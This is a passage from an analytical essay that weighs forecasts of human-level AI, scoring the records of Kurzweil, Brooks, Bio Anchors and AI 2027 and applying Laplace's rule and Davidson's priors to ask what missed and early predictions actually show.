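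A prediction that comes true late is still a miss for anyone who planned around the date, but judging Kurzweil's method also requires knowing whether his errors are a fixed number of years or grow with the length of the forecast. His 1999 forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029 points to 2039 if he is always about ten years early, or to 2059 if everything takes twice as long as he thinks. Armstrong proposed scoring the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039 to find out which pattern fits. The progress of language models since 2020 makes it risky to apply either correction to all of Kurzweil's predictions, because those about software seem to have held up better than those about hardware and the body.

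### A sceptic who marks himself

Brooks, a roboticist, published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight on January 1, 2018. He promised to review it every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. His dates come in three forms: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, and "not in my lifetime," meaning not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) explains that a "no earlier than 2019" prediction is accurate if the event had not happened by the end of 2018. He had 14 fully accurate predictions by then.

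In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his eighth review, Brooks concluded that his list had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic," though many readers in 2018 had thought he was far too gloomy. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent.

*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), Brooks's latest review of his own record, settles seven more predictions before their dates and leaves 19 open, including five marked "not in my lifetime." One of the seven says that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading service, operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so Brooks sees no way for it to reach 50 in 2027. He is very probably right, but an outside scorer would have waited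 until 2028 to settle the prediction.

The format of Brooks's predictions helps his score, because a "no earlier than" date can fail only if something happens too soon. It counts as accurate even if the thing never happens. Only nine of the 43 rows in his tables contain a "by" date. Someone who knew nothing about robots would have scored even better by writing "no earlier than 2040" in every row. Brooks's dates were informative in 2018 because companies were promising the same things much sooner, but his tables don't score the companies' dates alongside his.

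The "by" dates are a harder test, and he has missed some. He expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, but in January Blue Origin paused its flights for two years to concentrate on the Moon, and Virgin Galactic was still building new vehicles.

Brooks also decides what his words mean. He added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived but differ from what people had promised. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but he doesn't consider them truly driverless because remote staff can tell a car what to do when its software needs help. He counted such cars anyway for his prediction about fifty cities, which made it easier to refute. But he also predicted that driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would come to a major US city no earlier than 2032. Someone who counted Waymo's cars there would score that prediction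 as too pessimistic by years.

His best-known success in AI has a similar weakness. He predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, though he admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the year. But language models are a form of deep learning, so the prediction as worded has not come true yet.

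Brooks has earned a good reputation for judging how slowly machines spread through streets, homes and space, but his predictions closest to human-level AI are still open. For example, he predicted that before 2048 no robot would seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog, and that in his lifetime none would understand people as a six-year-old does.

### Forecasts built on models

Some forecasts come with their working. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the Open Philanthropy Project, published a report that readers call Bio Anchors. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, using comparisons with brains and evolution, and how fast the computation available to AI developers was growing. The date follows from the two:

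years to wait = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Growth here means growth in "effective" computation, which is raw computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's central date was in the 2050s.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviews Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Cotra was right that more computing power would drive progress, and her estimates of spending growth and the falling price of computation were close. But she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed that their efficiency would improve by about 30 percent a year, while later data showed about 200 percent.

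That error can shift a forecast by about five years. Raw computation grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Suppose human-level AI needs ten billion times the effective computation available in 2020. If algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, effective computation grows by a factor of 4.7 a year and the wait is about 15 years. If they improve at the rate in the later data, it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year and the wait is just under ten years.

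Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source covered efficiency gains on a single image-recognition task, where the computation required had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 percent a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on a narrow, popular test would overstate general progress. It understated general progress, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that task, while many remained at the frontier. Tom Davidson's updated model, which added AI speeding up its own development, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra had moved her own forecast to about 2040 by 2022.

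*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that none of this rescues the report, because what counts is the accuracy of the final answer, and multiplying estimates works only when each is roughly right. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or 4.7. But a single factor with no connection to reality ruins the product. The reply's example is Cotra's estimate of all the computation done by animals during evolution, more than 90 percent of which comes from nematode worms. Alexander answers that the extreme estimates cancel out, and that keeping only the comparison with a human brain would barely change the date.

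A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed the date in advance, so that a better figure for algorithms would have led to an adjustment somewhere else. We can't tell from the finished report whether this happened. But because Cotra published her inputs, other people could find the bad one and recalculate, which nobody can do with Kurzweil's or Brooks's judgment. Her date also hasn't failed yet. If human-level AI arrives in 2045, the 2050s will have been a closer forecast than 2027.

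*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025, has so far erred the other way. It describes programming being automated in early 2027 and superintelligence following within the year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. So the scenario was never every author's central estimate, and its many details made it less likely to come true in full.

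The AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own scenario, AI 2027, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. At a pace of 75 percent, something the scenario puts a year away takes 16 months. The project estimated the overall pace at about 65 percent.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
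| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, while admitting that some were easy because they were already true at publication.

In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to the 70 to 90 percent quoted above. Some of the increase may come from a change in scoring, because the authors had dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slower than predicted. The method of averaging matters as much. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 percent, or 84 percent with a median. The authors rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions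 were about computing power. Both choices are defensible, but the two estimates would have been comparable if the list of predictions and the formula had been fixed in 2025.

In the August marking, some non-numerical predictions were clearly wrong. China had not merged its AI projects, the leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security, and the forecast of public concern about AI was the largest error.

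The authors' dates for automated programming have moved in both directions. They moved later during 2025, and by early 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it forward to mid-2028, and the August revision made the forecasts slightly earlier again. This record doesn't fit the critics' complaint that the date recedes by a year every year. But the authors now make their dates conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. A missed date will therefore not count against them if governments slow AI down, and anyone scoring the forecasts will have to decide whether governments did so.

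### Why older records teach so little

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more and found he could learn little from it. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 study forecast "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asks whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would count. Other forecasts were precise but lacked the data to check them. For example, a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 is hard to check because the available sources have no figures for 2000.

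Long-range forecasters also seldom gave probabilities. Getting half of one's predictions right is excellent for someone who was 50 percent sure of each, but poor for someone who was 90 percent sure. There was usually no baseline to show whether the questions were hard. The people who made or paid for even prominent studies seem never to have checked them, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. Hardly any study could show which technique had helped, and past questions often differ from the ones a reader wants answered now.

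The best data Muehlhauser found were from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Tetlock could compare their accuracy with random guessing, which would be right a third of the time on a question like that. Accuracy fell toward chance for forecasts around five years ahead, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published in 2005, and the questions were mostly about politics and economics.

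Kurzweil's and Brooks's lists both lack probabilities and a baseline. The AI Futures Project now publishes probabilities for different years, so readers will be able to calculate Brier scores for its forecasts.

### From next year's scores to the final date

If people who forecast the next year or two well also had better dates for human-level AI, we could judge those dates without waiting for the outcome. Matthews (2026) argues in *The AI people have been right a lot* that they do. In 2015, as a journalist, he dismissed the people who expected AI to transform society. He now says that several of them have also been accurate about the near term. At the end of 2024, Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made predictions about AI in 2025 that were very close, except that they guessed much too low on revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment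 in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the actual figure was on track for $650 to $700 billion.

This is real evidence, since these people held an unpopular view and events moved toward it. But the sample is selected, because the people Matthews remembers from a 2015 conference are the ones who became prominent. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier circle of futurists whose similar speculation went badly. A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, marks one of his intermediate claims as wrong because Chinese models had stayed within three to six months of the American ones. It leaves his main claim, AGI by 2027, open.

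Luu's comparison of futurists gives some support to a weaker version of the argument. The more accurate forecasters knew their subject in depth and learned from their mistakes, while those who applied one big idea to everything did badly. But Luu picked the accurate forecasters from memory. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, got 100 percent largely by betting against rash claims, which is a good way to win bets but doesn't help much in predicting when anything new will arrive.

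However, the survey and tournament results described earlier showed no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about the long run. Cotra's own record is mixed. She did well on 2025 and made new forecasts in January 2026. By March, those about software already looked much too conservative, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. That summer, the newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) added that her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal seemed to have failed too, though on a closer look the case was ambiguous. Todd's forecasts also improved after he saw that the faster trend of 2024 was continuing, which suggests that some short-range skill is noticing the current trend.

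In Cotra's formula, the date of human-level AI depends on how fast computation grows and how much of it human-level AI needs. A good short-range record tests only the growth rate, so a forecaster with such a record could still be wrong about the amount needed by a factor of a thousand. If computation grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, that mistake moves the date by about three years. If it grows by a factor of 2, which is possible if investment slows, the mistake moves the date by about ten years.

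Questions about the near future are most useful when forecasters who expect human-level AI at different dates disagree about the answers. Suppose a reader gives a 25 percent chance to a theory on which human-level AI arrives by 2030. If an event is 80 percent likely on that theory and 60 percent likely otherwise, seeing it happen raises the reader's 25 percent only to 31. If the event is only 20 percent likely otherwise, seeing it raises the figure to 57. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 around a 6 percent chance of coming true. The essay credits the company for committing itself, but expresses a wish that it had also predicted what should happen on the way.

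## What failed predictions are evidence for

Checking confirms several of the famous missed dates, including two of Simon's, and 15 of the 95 collected predictions had failed by 2012. The popular argument uses misses like these to draw a conclusion about dates that are still in the future. That inference can be wrong even if every quotation is accurate.

### What a miss rules out

An observation favors one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under the first. A 1960 prediction that human-level AI would exist by 1980 was certain to fail whether human-level AI arrives in 2035 or never arrives, so its failure doesn't change the relative odds of those two outcomes.

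Each year that passes without human-level AI does rule out one possible arrival date. Suppose that in 1960 someone gave a 25 percent chance to each of four possibilities: human-level AI arrives by 1980, from 1981 to 2026, from 2027 to 2060, or after 2060 or never. If it doesn't exist at the end of 2026, the first two are ruled out and the chances of the other two double to 50 percent each.

A failed prediction is evidence against the forecaster's method. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to have a good method, which gets dates right 60 percent of the time, or a poor one, which gets them right 10 percent of the time. After one miss, the odds of a good method against a poor one are 0.4 to 0.9, so the probability that the method is good falls from 50 percent to 31 percent. A second, unrelated miss lowers it to 16 percent.

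A discredited forecast should leave a reader's estimate where it was before the forecast, but readers often treat it as a reason to expect the opposite. Suppose a reader gives human-level AI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2035. An expert then predicts that it will, and the reader thinks the expert is six times as likely to predict this if it is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, which is 60 percent. If the reader later learns that the expert's method is worthless, the factor of six becomes one and the estimate returns to 20 percent. It should fall below 20 percent only if the expert is more likely to make this prediction when it is false than when it is true, and nobody has shown this of AI experts.

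A known pattern of error is more useful than a record of failure. If a company leader's promises usually come true a year late, a reader can add a year to the next one. Readers can't work out a similar correction for human-level AI from the 95 predictions because of censoring.

### Fifteen failures or three

The more separate failures there are, the more they count against the method. Suppose a reader starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible for such forecasts. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next forecast succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). For 15 failures, that is 1/17, or about 6 percent.

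The formula assumes that the failures are independent, but all 15 predictions failed because of the same fact, that no human-level AI existed by 2012. If 150 people had published such predictions instead of 15, the formula would give 1/152, or less than 1 percent, although the state of AI would be the same.

The early forecasters also had reasons in common. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recall that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s thought great chess playing contained the core of human intelligence, so that explaining one would explain the other. That idea turned out to be wrong, and everyone who had relied on it made the same mistake. Moravec later wrote that John McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the "then-plausible goal" of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade, which suggests that such optimism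 was widespread in the field.

If the 15 failures amount to only three independent cases, the chance that the next forecast succeeds is 1/5, or 20 percent. Statisticians have a standard adjustment for this. When each pair of cases has a correlation of *r*, *n* cases are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent ones, and 15 shrink to three when *r* is about 0.29. Nobody has measured *r* for AI forecasts, so three is only an illustration, but the true number must be well below 15.

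A forecast of roughly what year human-level AI will arrive can be too early or too late. If "2035" has a 94 percent chance of being wrong, part of that is the chance that it arrives years earlier. So neither 6 nor 20 percent is the probability that human-level AI will arrive by a given date.

### Seventy years without human-level AI

A better version of the argument drops the forecasters and counts the years. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then takes the share of successes. It is the same calculation as before, with years in place of forecasts. After *n* years without human-level AI, the chance of getting it within the next *m* years is

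1 − [(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)] = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

because each denominator cancels the numerator after it.

AI research is usually dated from the Dartmouth conference of 1956. In 1976, the rule gave a 20/41, or 49 percent, chance of human-level AI within the next 20 years. In 2026, for anyone who thinks it has not arrived yet, the chance is 20/91, or 22 percent. Another 50 years without success cut the estimate by more than half, but it is still too high to dismiss.

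Under the rule, the chance of success reaches 50 percent after another *n* + 1 years. In 1976 that meant 1997, and in 2026 it means 2097, so someone who followed the rule would have moved their date back by two years for every year that passed. The rule also doesn't support the idea that AI is "overdue."

Its major weakness is that it considers only how much time has passed. It gives 22 percent whether the field has a hundred researchers or a hundred thousand, and whether their machines play checkers or prove theorems. Davidson (2021) tried to fix part of this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much research and computing power had gone into AI, and that nobody had built AGI yet. He then asked what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually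 any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that it starts out absurdly hopeful. It implies that in 1956 AI had a 50 percent chance of success in its first year and a 91 percent chance in its first ten. The result even depends on the unit of time. If an attempt takes two years instead of one, the chance for the first ten years is 83 percent, and if it takes a month, 99 percent. His remedy is to choose the probability of success in the first year from what we know about ambitious research. If that probability is 1/*N*, then with Davidson's preferred setting for how fast failures wear it down, the chance of success in the next *m* years becomes

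*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

and Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. Other choices of *N* make the seventy years look very different:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance for the next 20 years, as seen in 1976 | As seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 49% | 22% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 11% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's central choice) | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.9% | 1.8% |

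People who expected human-level AI to be very hard to build have learned almost nothing from its absence so far, because they didn't expect it to exist by now. Only people who expected it early have much reason to revise their views.

Choosing *N* is mostly a matter of judgment. One of Davidson's arguments uses 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to develop. They took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out projects that nobody finished, so the typical wait is probably longer. Davidson considers all his arguments about *N* fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

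Next he counted attempts by research effort instead of calendar years. In one version, every 1 percent increase in the total research done so far counts as an attempt. He assumed AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research in general, so a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many attempts as a year in an ordinary field. This raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4 percent to 8 percent.

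Another version counts each 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest system as an attempt. The price of computation had fallen by a factor of 100 billion since 1956, and Davidson expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036 while spending grew. This meant many attempts within a few years, which raised his estimate to 15 percent. Combining all three versions and giving some weight to AGI being impossible, he estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

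Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that nobody will build it by 2036. In his framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 percent must have believed from the start that building it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

As Davidson himself says, his 8 percent is only a starting point. Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report that the basic model treats every year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Real research is different because an attempt in 2026 builds on everything learned since 1956. The framework also deliberately excludes evidence about how close today's systems are to AGI, and nearly everything that has changed since Davidson wrote is evidence of that kind.

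### Why the early forecasts failed

A failed prediction is most relevant to a new forecast that makes the same mistake. The organizers of the Dartmouth conference proposed that ten men working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improving machines. Armstrong and colleagues suggest this seemed sensible because the organizers had built careers on reducing complicated problems to simple models that worked. Computers also already did calculations that only very skilled people could do by hand, so understanding a sentence did not look any harder. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time.

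Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, gave the best contemporary diagnosis in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Programmers had got computers to show some simple forms of intelligent behavior, and they believed that all intelligent activities differ only in their degree of complexity. Together, he argued, these convinced them that a program could reproduce any mental performance. Success on a simple task therefore looked like the first step toward the whole, when it might have been more like climbing a tree to get to the moon. The 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes calls this mistake the "first-step fallacy" and adds that people who tried the second step usually found that the number of possibilities to search had exploded.

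Dreyfus named three things that people could do and the programs of his day could not: keep half-noticed information at the edge of attention, tell what is essential from what is accidental, and tolerate ambiguity. He thought two of his four types of intelligent activity depended on these abilities, and that real progress on those two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort," of which the brain was the only existing example.

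Taken literally, that last prediction was wrong, because ordinary digital computers now run language models that handle ambiguous sentences well. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. On that reading he was largely right, since today's models learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They also resemble a computer that Claude Shannon described in 1961, in which no single component has a simple, easily described job.

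Critics' predictions need checking as carefully as enthusiasts' do. In 1967 Hubert Dreyfus argued that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to be quick enough for ping-pong. Seymour Papert of MIT made fun of this claim in a draft reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and answered that it was a routine engineering question. Robots do now play ping-pong. Dreyfus was much better at explaining why the methods of 1965 would stall than at saying what machines could not do.

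### Work, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala offer another way to compare old and new forecasts. Some people expect AI to come from "grind," meaning hard work and money, and others think it needs new insights. Grind is fairly predictable. Managers who are not directly involved in a project often estimate its length well, and even video games, which take a lot of creative work, seldom miss their release dates by a very large margin. Insight is much harder to predict. Their main example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed, because mathematicians seldom tried to say when somebody would prove it. If AI needs insights, predicting it is harder still, because nobody can state what those insights are.

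On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that both the theorem and the proof are correct.

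The months before the proof bear out Armstrong and Sotala's claim that nobody can date an insight:

- In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, though it made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the function's relevant zeros obey the hypothesis, and Claude raised that to 67.2 percent.
- Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* told readers that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier.
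- The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem of any kind would fall by the end of the year.
- At the start of 2026 mathematicians had gone 166 years without a proof, so Laplace's rule gave the coming year a chance of 1/168, or 0.6 percent.

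These estimates all gave dates that were too late. The argument that human-level AI needs an undiscovered insight only supports a wide range of dates, including next year, though people often take it as a reason to expect a distant one. A forecaster who accepts the argument should be less confident both that human-level AI is near and that it is far.

The proof doesn't show that insight can now be produced by laborious search, because that depends on how Claude found it. In October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this earlier proof used many ideas people had toyed with but never managed to combine. If machines succeed by trying more combinations than people can, more computing power produces more insight,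 and insight becomes about as predictable as computing power. But Keating's first impression was that the proof of the full hypothesis is "completely different." Another Oxford mathematician, James Maynard, notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it, so we can't yet tell whether Claude found it through that kind of search.

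It also doesn't follow that machines can supply whatever insights human-level AI may need. Human-level AI lacks the exact statement that the Riemann hypothesis has, and no proof checker can tell whether an attempt at it has worked. Alpöge also says that he steered the project toward a promising approach before Claude made advances beyond his own command of the mathematics. Understanding AI says the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a machine could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. It also considers the opposite possibility, that improving AI models is a similar kind of mathematical problem and progress will now speed up.

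Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft of a second proof, written without AI. They are still checking it. If the proof is correct, people reached the result without AI at about the same time, and the forecasts that expected it later underestimated mathematicians as well as AI.

### Old reasons and new ones

Today's forecasters have kept some of the old reasons for expecting AI soon and dropped others.

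| Reason behind early forecasts | Does it recur? |
|---|---|
| Success on one hard task is a first step to all the others | Yes, when people argue from mathematics or programming to everything else. It is a better argument than it was, because one model now does many different tasks |
| Tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines, and easy ones are easy | Much less, because researchers have seen it fail |
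| Scientists will soon know how people think and can copy it | Hardly. Today's models learn from data without a theory of the mind |
| Hardware will match the brain, and AI will follow | Yes, but now with measurements of how performance improves with computing power |
| The forecaster has a feeling about it | Yes, in interviews and surveys |
| Early dates attract money | Yes, with far more money at stake |

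The hardware argument has changed most. Moravec could only compare the speed of chips with an estimate for the brain. Forecasters now have years of data on what happens when developers train larger models, and Sarma and colleagues count the regularities in that data, along with trends in computing power and investment, among the inputs with predictive value. But they also find that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration. And as Armstrong and Sotala objected, a forecast from computing power assumes that no new insight is necessary, which someone still has to argue for. Steady improvement under current methods is some evidence for that assumption, but it can't prove that the improvement will continue to human level.

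The pressure to exaggerate is old too. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* that AI researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was scarce, and he warned against a repeat.

So the premise that today's forecasts are "of the same kind" is about half true. A chief executive's forecast that gives only a date for AGI has much in common with the forecasts of the 1960s. This is less true of forecasts from a model with published inputs and probabilities for different years, although they may turn out just as wrong for different reasons.

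### The sceptics and their critics

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues against near-term dates for AGI by citing recent projections rather than those of Simon or Minsky. He says the recent projections have been very inaccurate, and that they made AI companies enormously rich on a promise to build AGI that the companies have yet to keep. He counts people who warn about AI among those who spread the hype, because their warnings were free publicity.

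The financial incentive to predict early dates is the strongest part of this argument, and it would matter even if no past prediction had failed. An executive who is raising capital has a reason to name an early date if the evidence supports one, and nearly as much reason if it doesn't, so the prediction gives listeners very little evidence. This justifies ignoring many announcements from company leaders, but the argument is weaker against forecasters with nothing to sell. It also gives listeners reason to keep their earlier estimate rather than lower it.

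Marcus also gives technical reasons. In the summer of 2025 he listed failures of language models, including false statements, poor planning, illegal chess moves and trouble with unfamiliar situations, and wrote that expecting solutions to all of them within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief." He added that the final stage of development is always hard in AI, as with Waymo's cars, which could drive around Menlo Park a decade earlier but had not yet driven through a winter in Buffalo.

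Marcus's deadline falls between the middle of 2027 and the middle of 2028, so it is still open. One item on his list now looks weaker. He saw no evidence that language models could outcompete human scientists except at menial work, but since September 2026 AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems in mathematics. This doesn't weaken his points about reliability, because a proof checker catches a model's errors in mathematics and nothing comparable exists for most other work. Marcus doesn't claim that AGI is impossible or even very remote. He writes that 10 or 20 years would not be a long time to prepare, so he and many of the people he criticizes disagree by a decade or two.

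Scott Alexander has objected to a cruder argument, which dismisses a warning about AI by listing past false alarms about unrelated things. Such a list doesn't show how often warnings of the relevant kind come true. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to Marcus, whose examples concern the same technology and often the same companies. It applies in part to anyone who dismisses a forecast from 2026 just because Simon's 1960 prediction failed, since the two are about the same subject but rest on mostly different evidence.

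In reply, Muehlhauser agrees that AI scientists were too optimistic from about 1956 to 1973, though popular accounts exaggerate how optimistic the best-known quotations were. But he doubts that the boom of the early 1980s was another example of this. It was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task, and few people expected them to lead to human-level AI. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984 to warn colleagues against promising too much.

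If Muehlhauser is right, there was only one long episode of hype about human-level AI before the present one, not a repeated cycle. After one failure, the formula used earlier gives the next case a 1/3 chance of success, which is low but does not rule success out. Still, most of the computer scientists in the 1972 poll expected human-level AI too soon, so sceptics can reasonably say that a whole profession has been wrong before.

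Marcus worries that false alarms will leave the public like the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. After a few false alarms, the villagers were right to stop treating the boy's shouts as evidence of a wolf, but a wolf was still as likely to come as before his first shout.

### The opposite inference

By late 2026 many people were making the reverse argument, that AI has progressed faster than forecasters expected, so the Singularity must be near. This argument has the same weaknesses.

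When something happens earlier than forecast, that is evidence against the method behind the forecast. It gives readers less reason to rely on a survey date in the 2040s, but it doesn't supply a better date. The size of the error matters only for similar forecasts. Someone whose forecast for a mathematics benchmark was two years too late should probably make their next benchmark forecast earlier, but they can't simply subtract two years, or twenty, from a date for human-level AI.

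The recent errors share causes as much as the old ones did. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, progress beat expectations on all four AI questions. With a uniform prior on the rate of underestimates, four independent underestimates would give an 83 percent chance that the next forecast is also too low. If all four had a single cause, the chance is 67 percent. Sarma and colleagues see a stronger signal in the fact that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. It is somewhat stronger, but the people behind all three were watching the same language models improve.

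Fast progress in mathematics may not mean that the Singularity is near. After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A sign named in advance is better evidence than one chosen afterward, because nobody can have picked it to fit what happened. But it is good evidence only if it would be unlikely to appear without the danger. If machines can become superb at problems with checkable answers while staying mediocre at much else, the proof was likely whether or not the danger was present.

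Hanania distinguishes AI's capabilities from its effects on the world. People who predicted that AI would get much better very fast have been right, but the predicted transformation of the world, with growth, job losses and radical changes in daily life, has not yet happened. Hanania finds the lack of disruption more puzzling because the capabilities did arrive. The distinction matters here because the forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about capabilities, while the Singularity is a claim about effects on the world.

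The Singularity also requires a step beyond human-level AI, an intelligence explosion. Suppose recent progress persuades someone to raise the chance of human-level AI by 2035 from 30 percent to 50, and that they put the chance of an intelligence explosion soon afterward, if it arrives, at 40 percent. Their probability for the whole sequence rises from 12 percent to 20. That is a large increase and would justify a good deal of preparation, but it doesn't justify announcing that the Singularity is coming. Anyone who concludes from a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a machine able to do everything will follow is making the inference Dreyfus warned about in 1965, though from a far more capable machine.

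### Conclusions the record allows

| Conclusion | Standing | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI scientists have made confident dated predictions that failed | Supported | The original texts survive, and the dates have passed |
| An expert's bare date for human-level AI deserves little weight | Supported | Experts' dates differ by decades, and nobody has had feedback on a correct one |
| Forecasts that depend on new insights need wide ranges in both directions | Supported | The early forecasters expected too much, and nearly everyone expected the Riemann proof too late |
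| Many recent forecasts of AI capabilities were too slow | Supported | Test scores and mathematical results beat them, though the errors share a cause |
| Published dates for human-level AI tend to be too early | Weakly supported | Early dates are likelier to reach print, but only dates that were too early could have failed so far |
| Company leaders' dates need a discount | Weakly supported | They gain from early dates, but few of their forecasts have clear scores |
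| The years without success make human-level AI less likely in the next 20 years | Weakly supported | The drop since 1976 is from 49% to 22% under Laplace's rule, but only from 5.9% to 5.1% under Davidson's central choice |
| The next forecast of AI capabilities will also be too slow | Weakly supported | The recent errors point that way, but forecasters may already have adjusted |
| Human-level AI will not arrive by 2035, because earlier dates failed | Unsupported | The earlier dates would have failed either way |
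| Any new AI forecast has a 94% chance of failing | Unsupported | The figure treats 15 connected failures as independent |
| Human-level AI is overdue after seventy years | Unsupported | Waiting does not by itself bring success closer |
| The Singularity is near, because forecasters were too slow | Unsupported | The errors concern capabilities, and the Singularity requires further steps |
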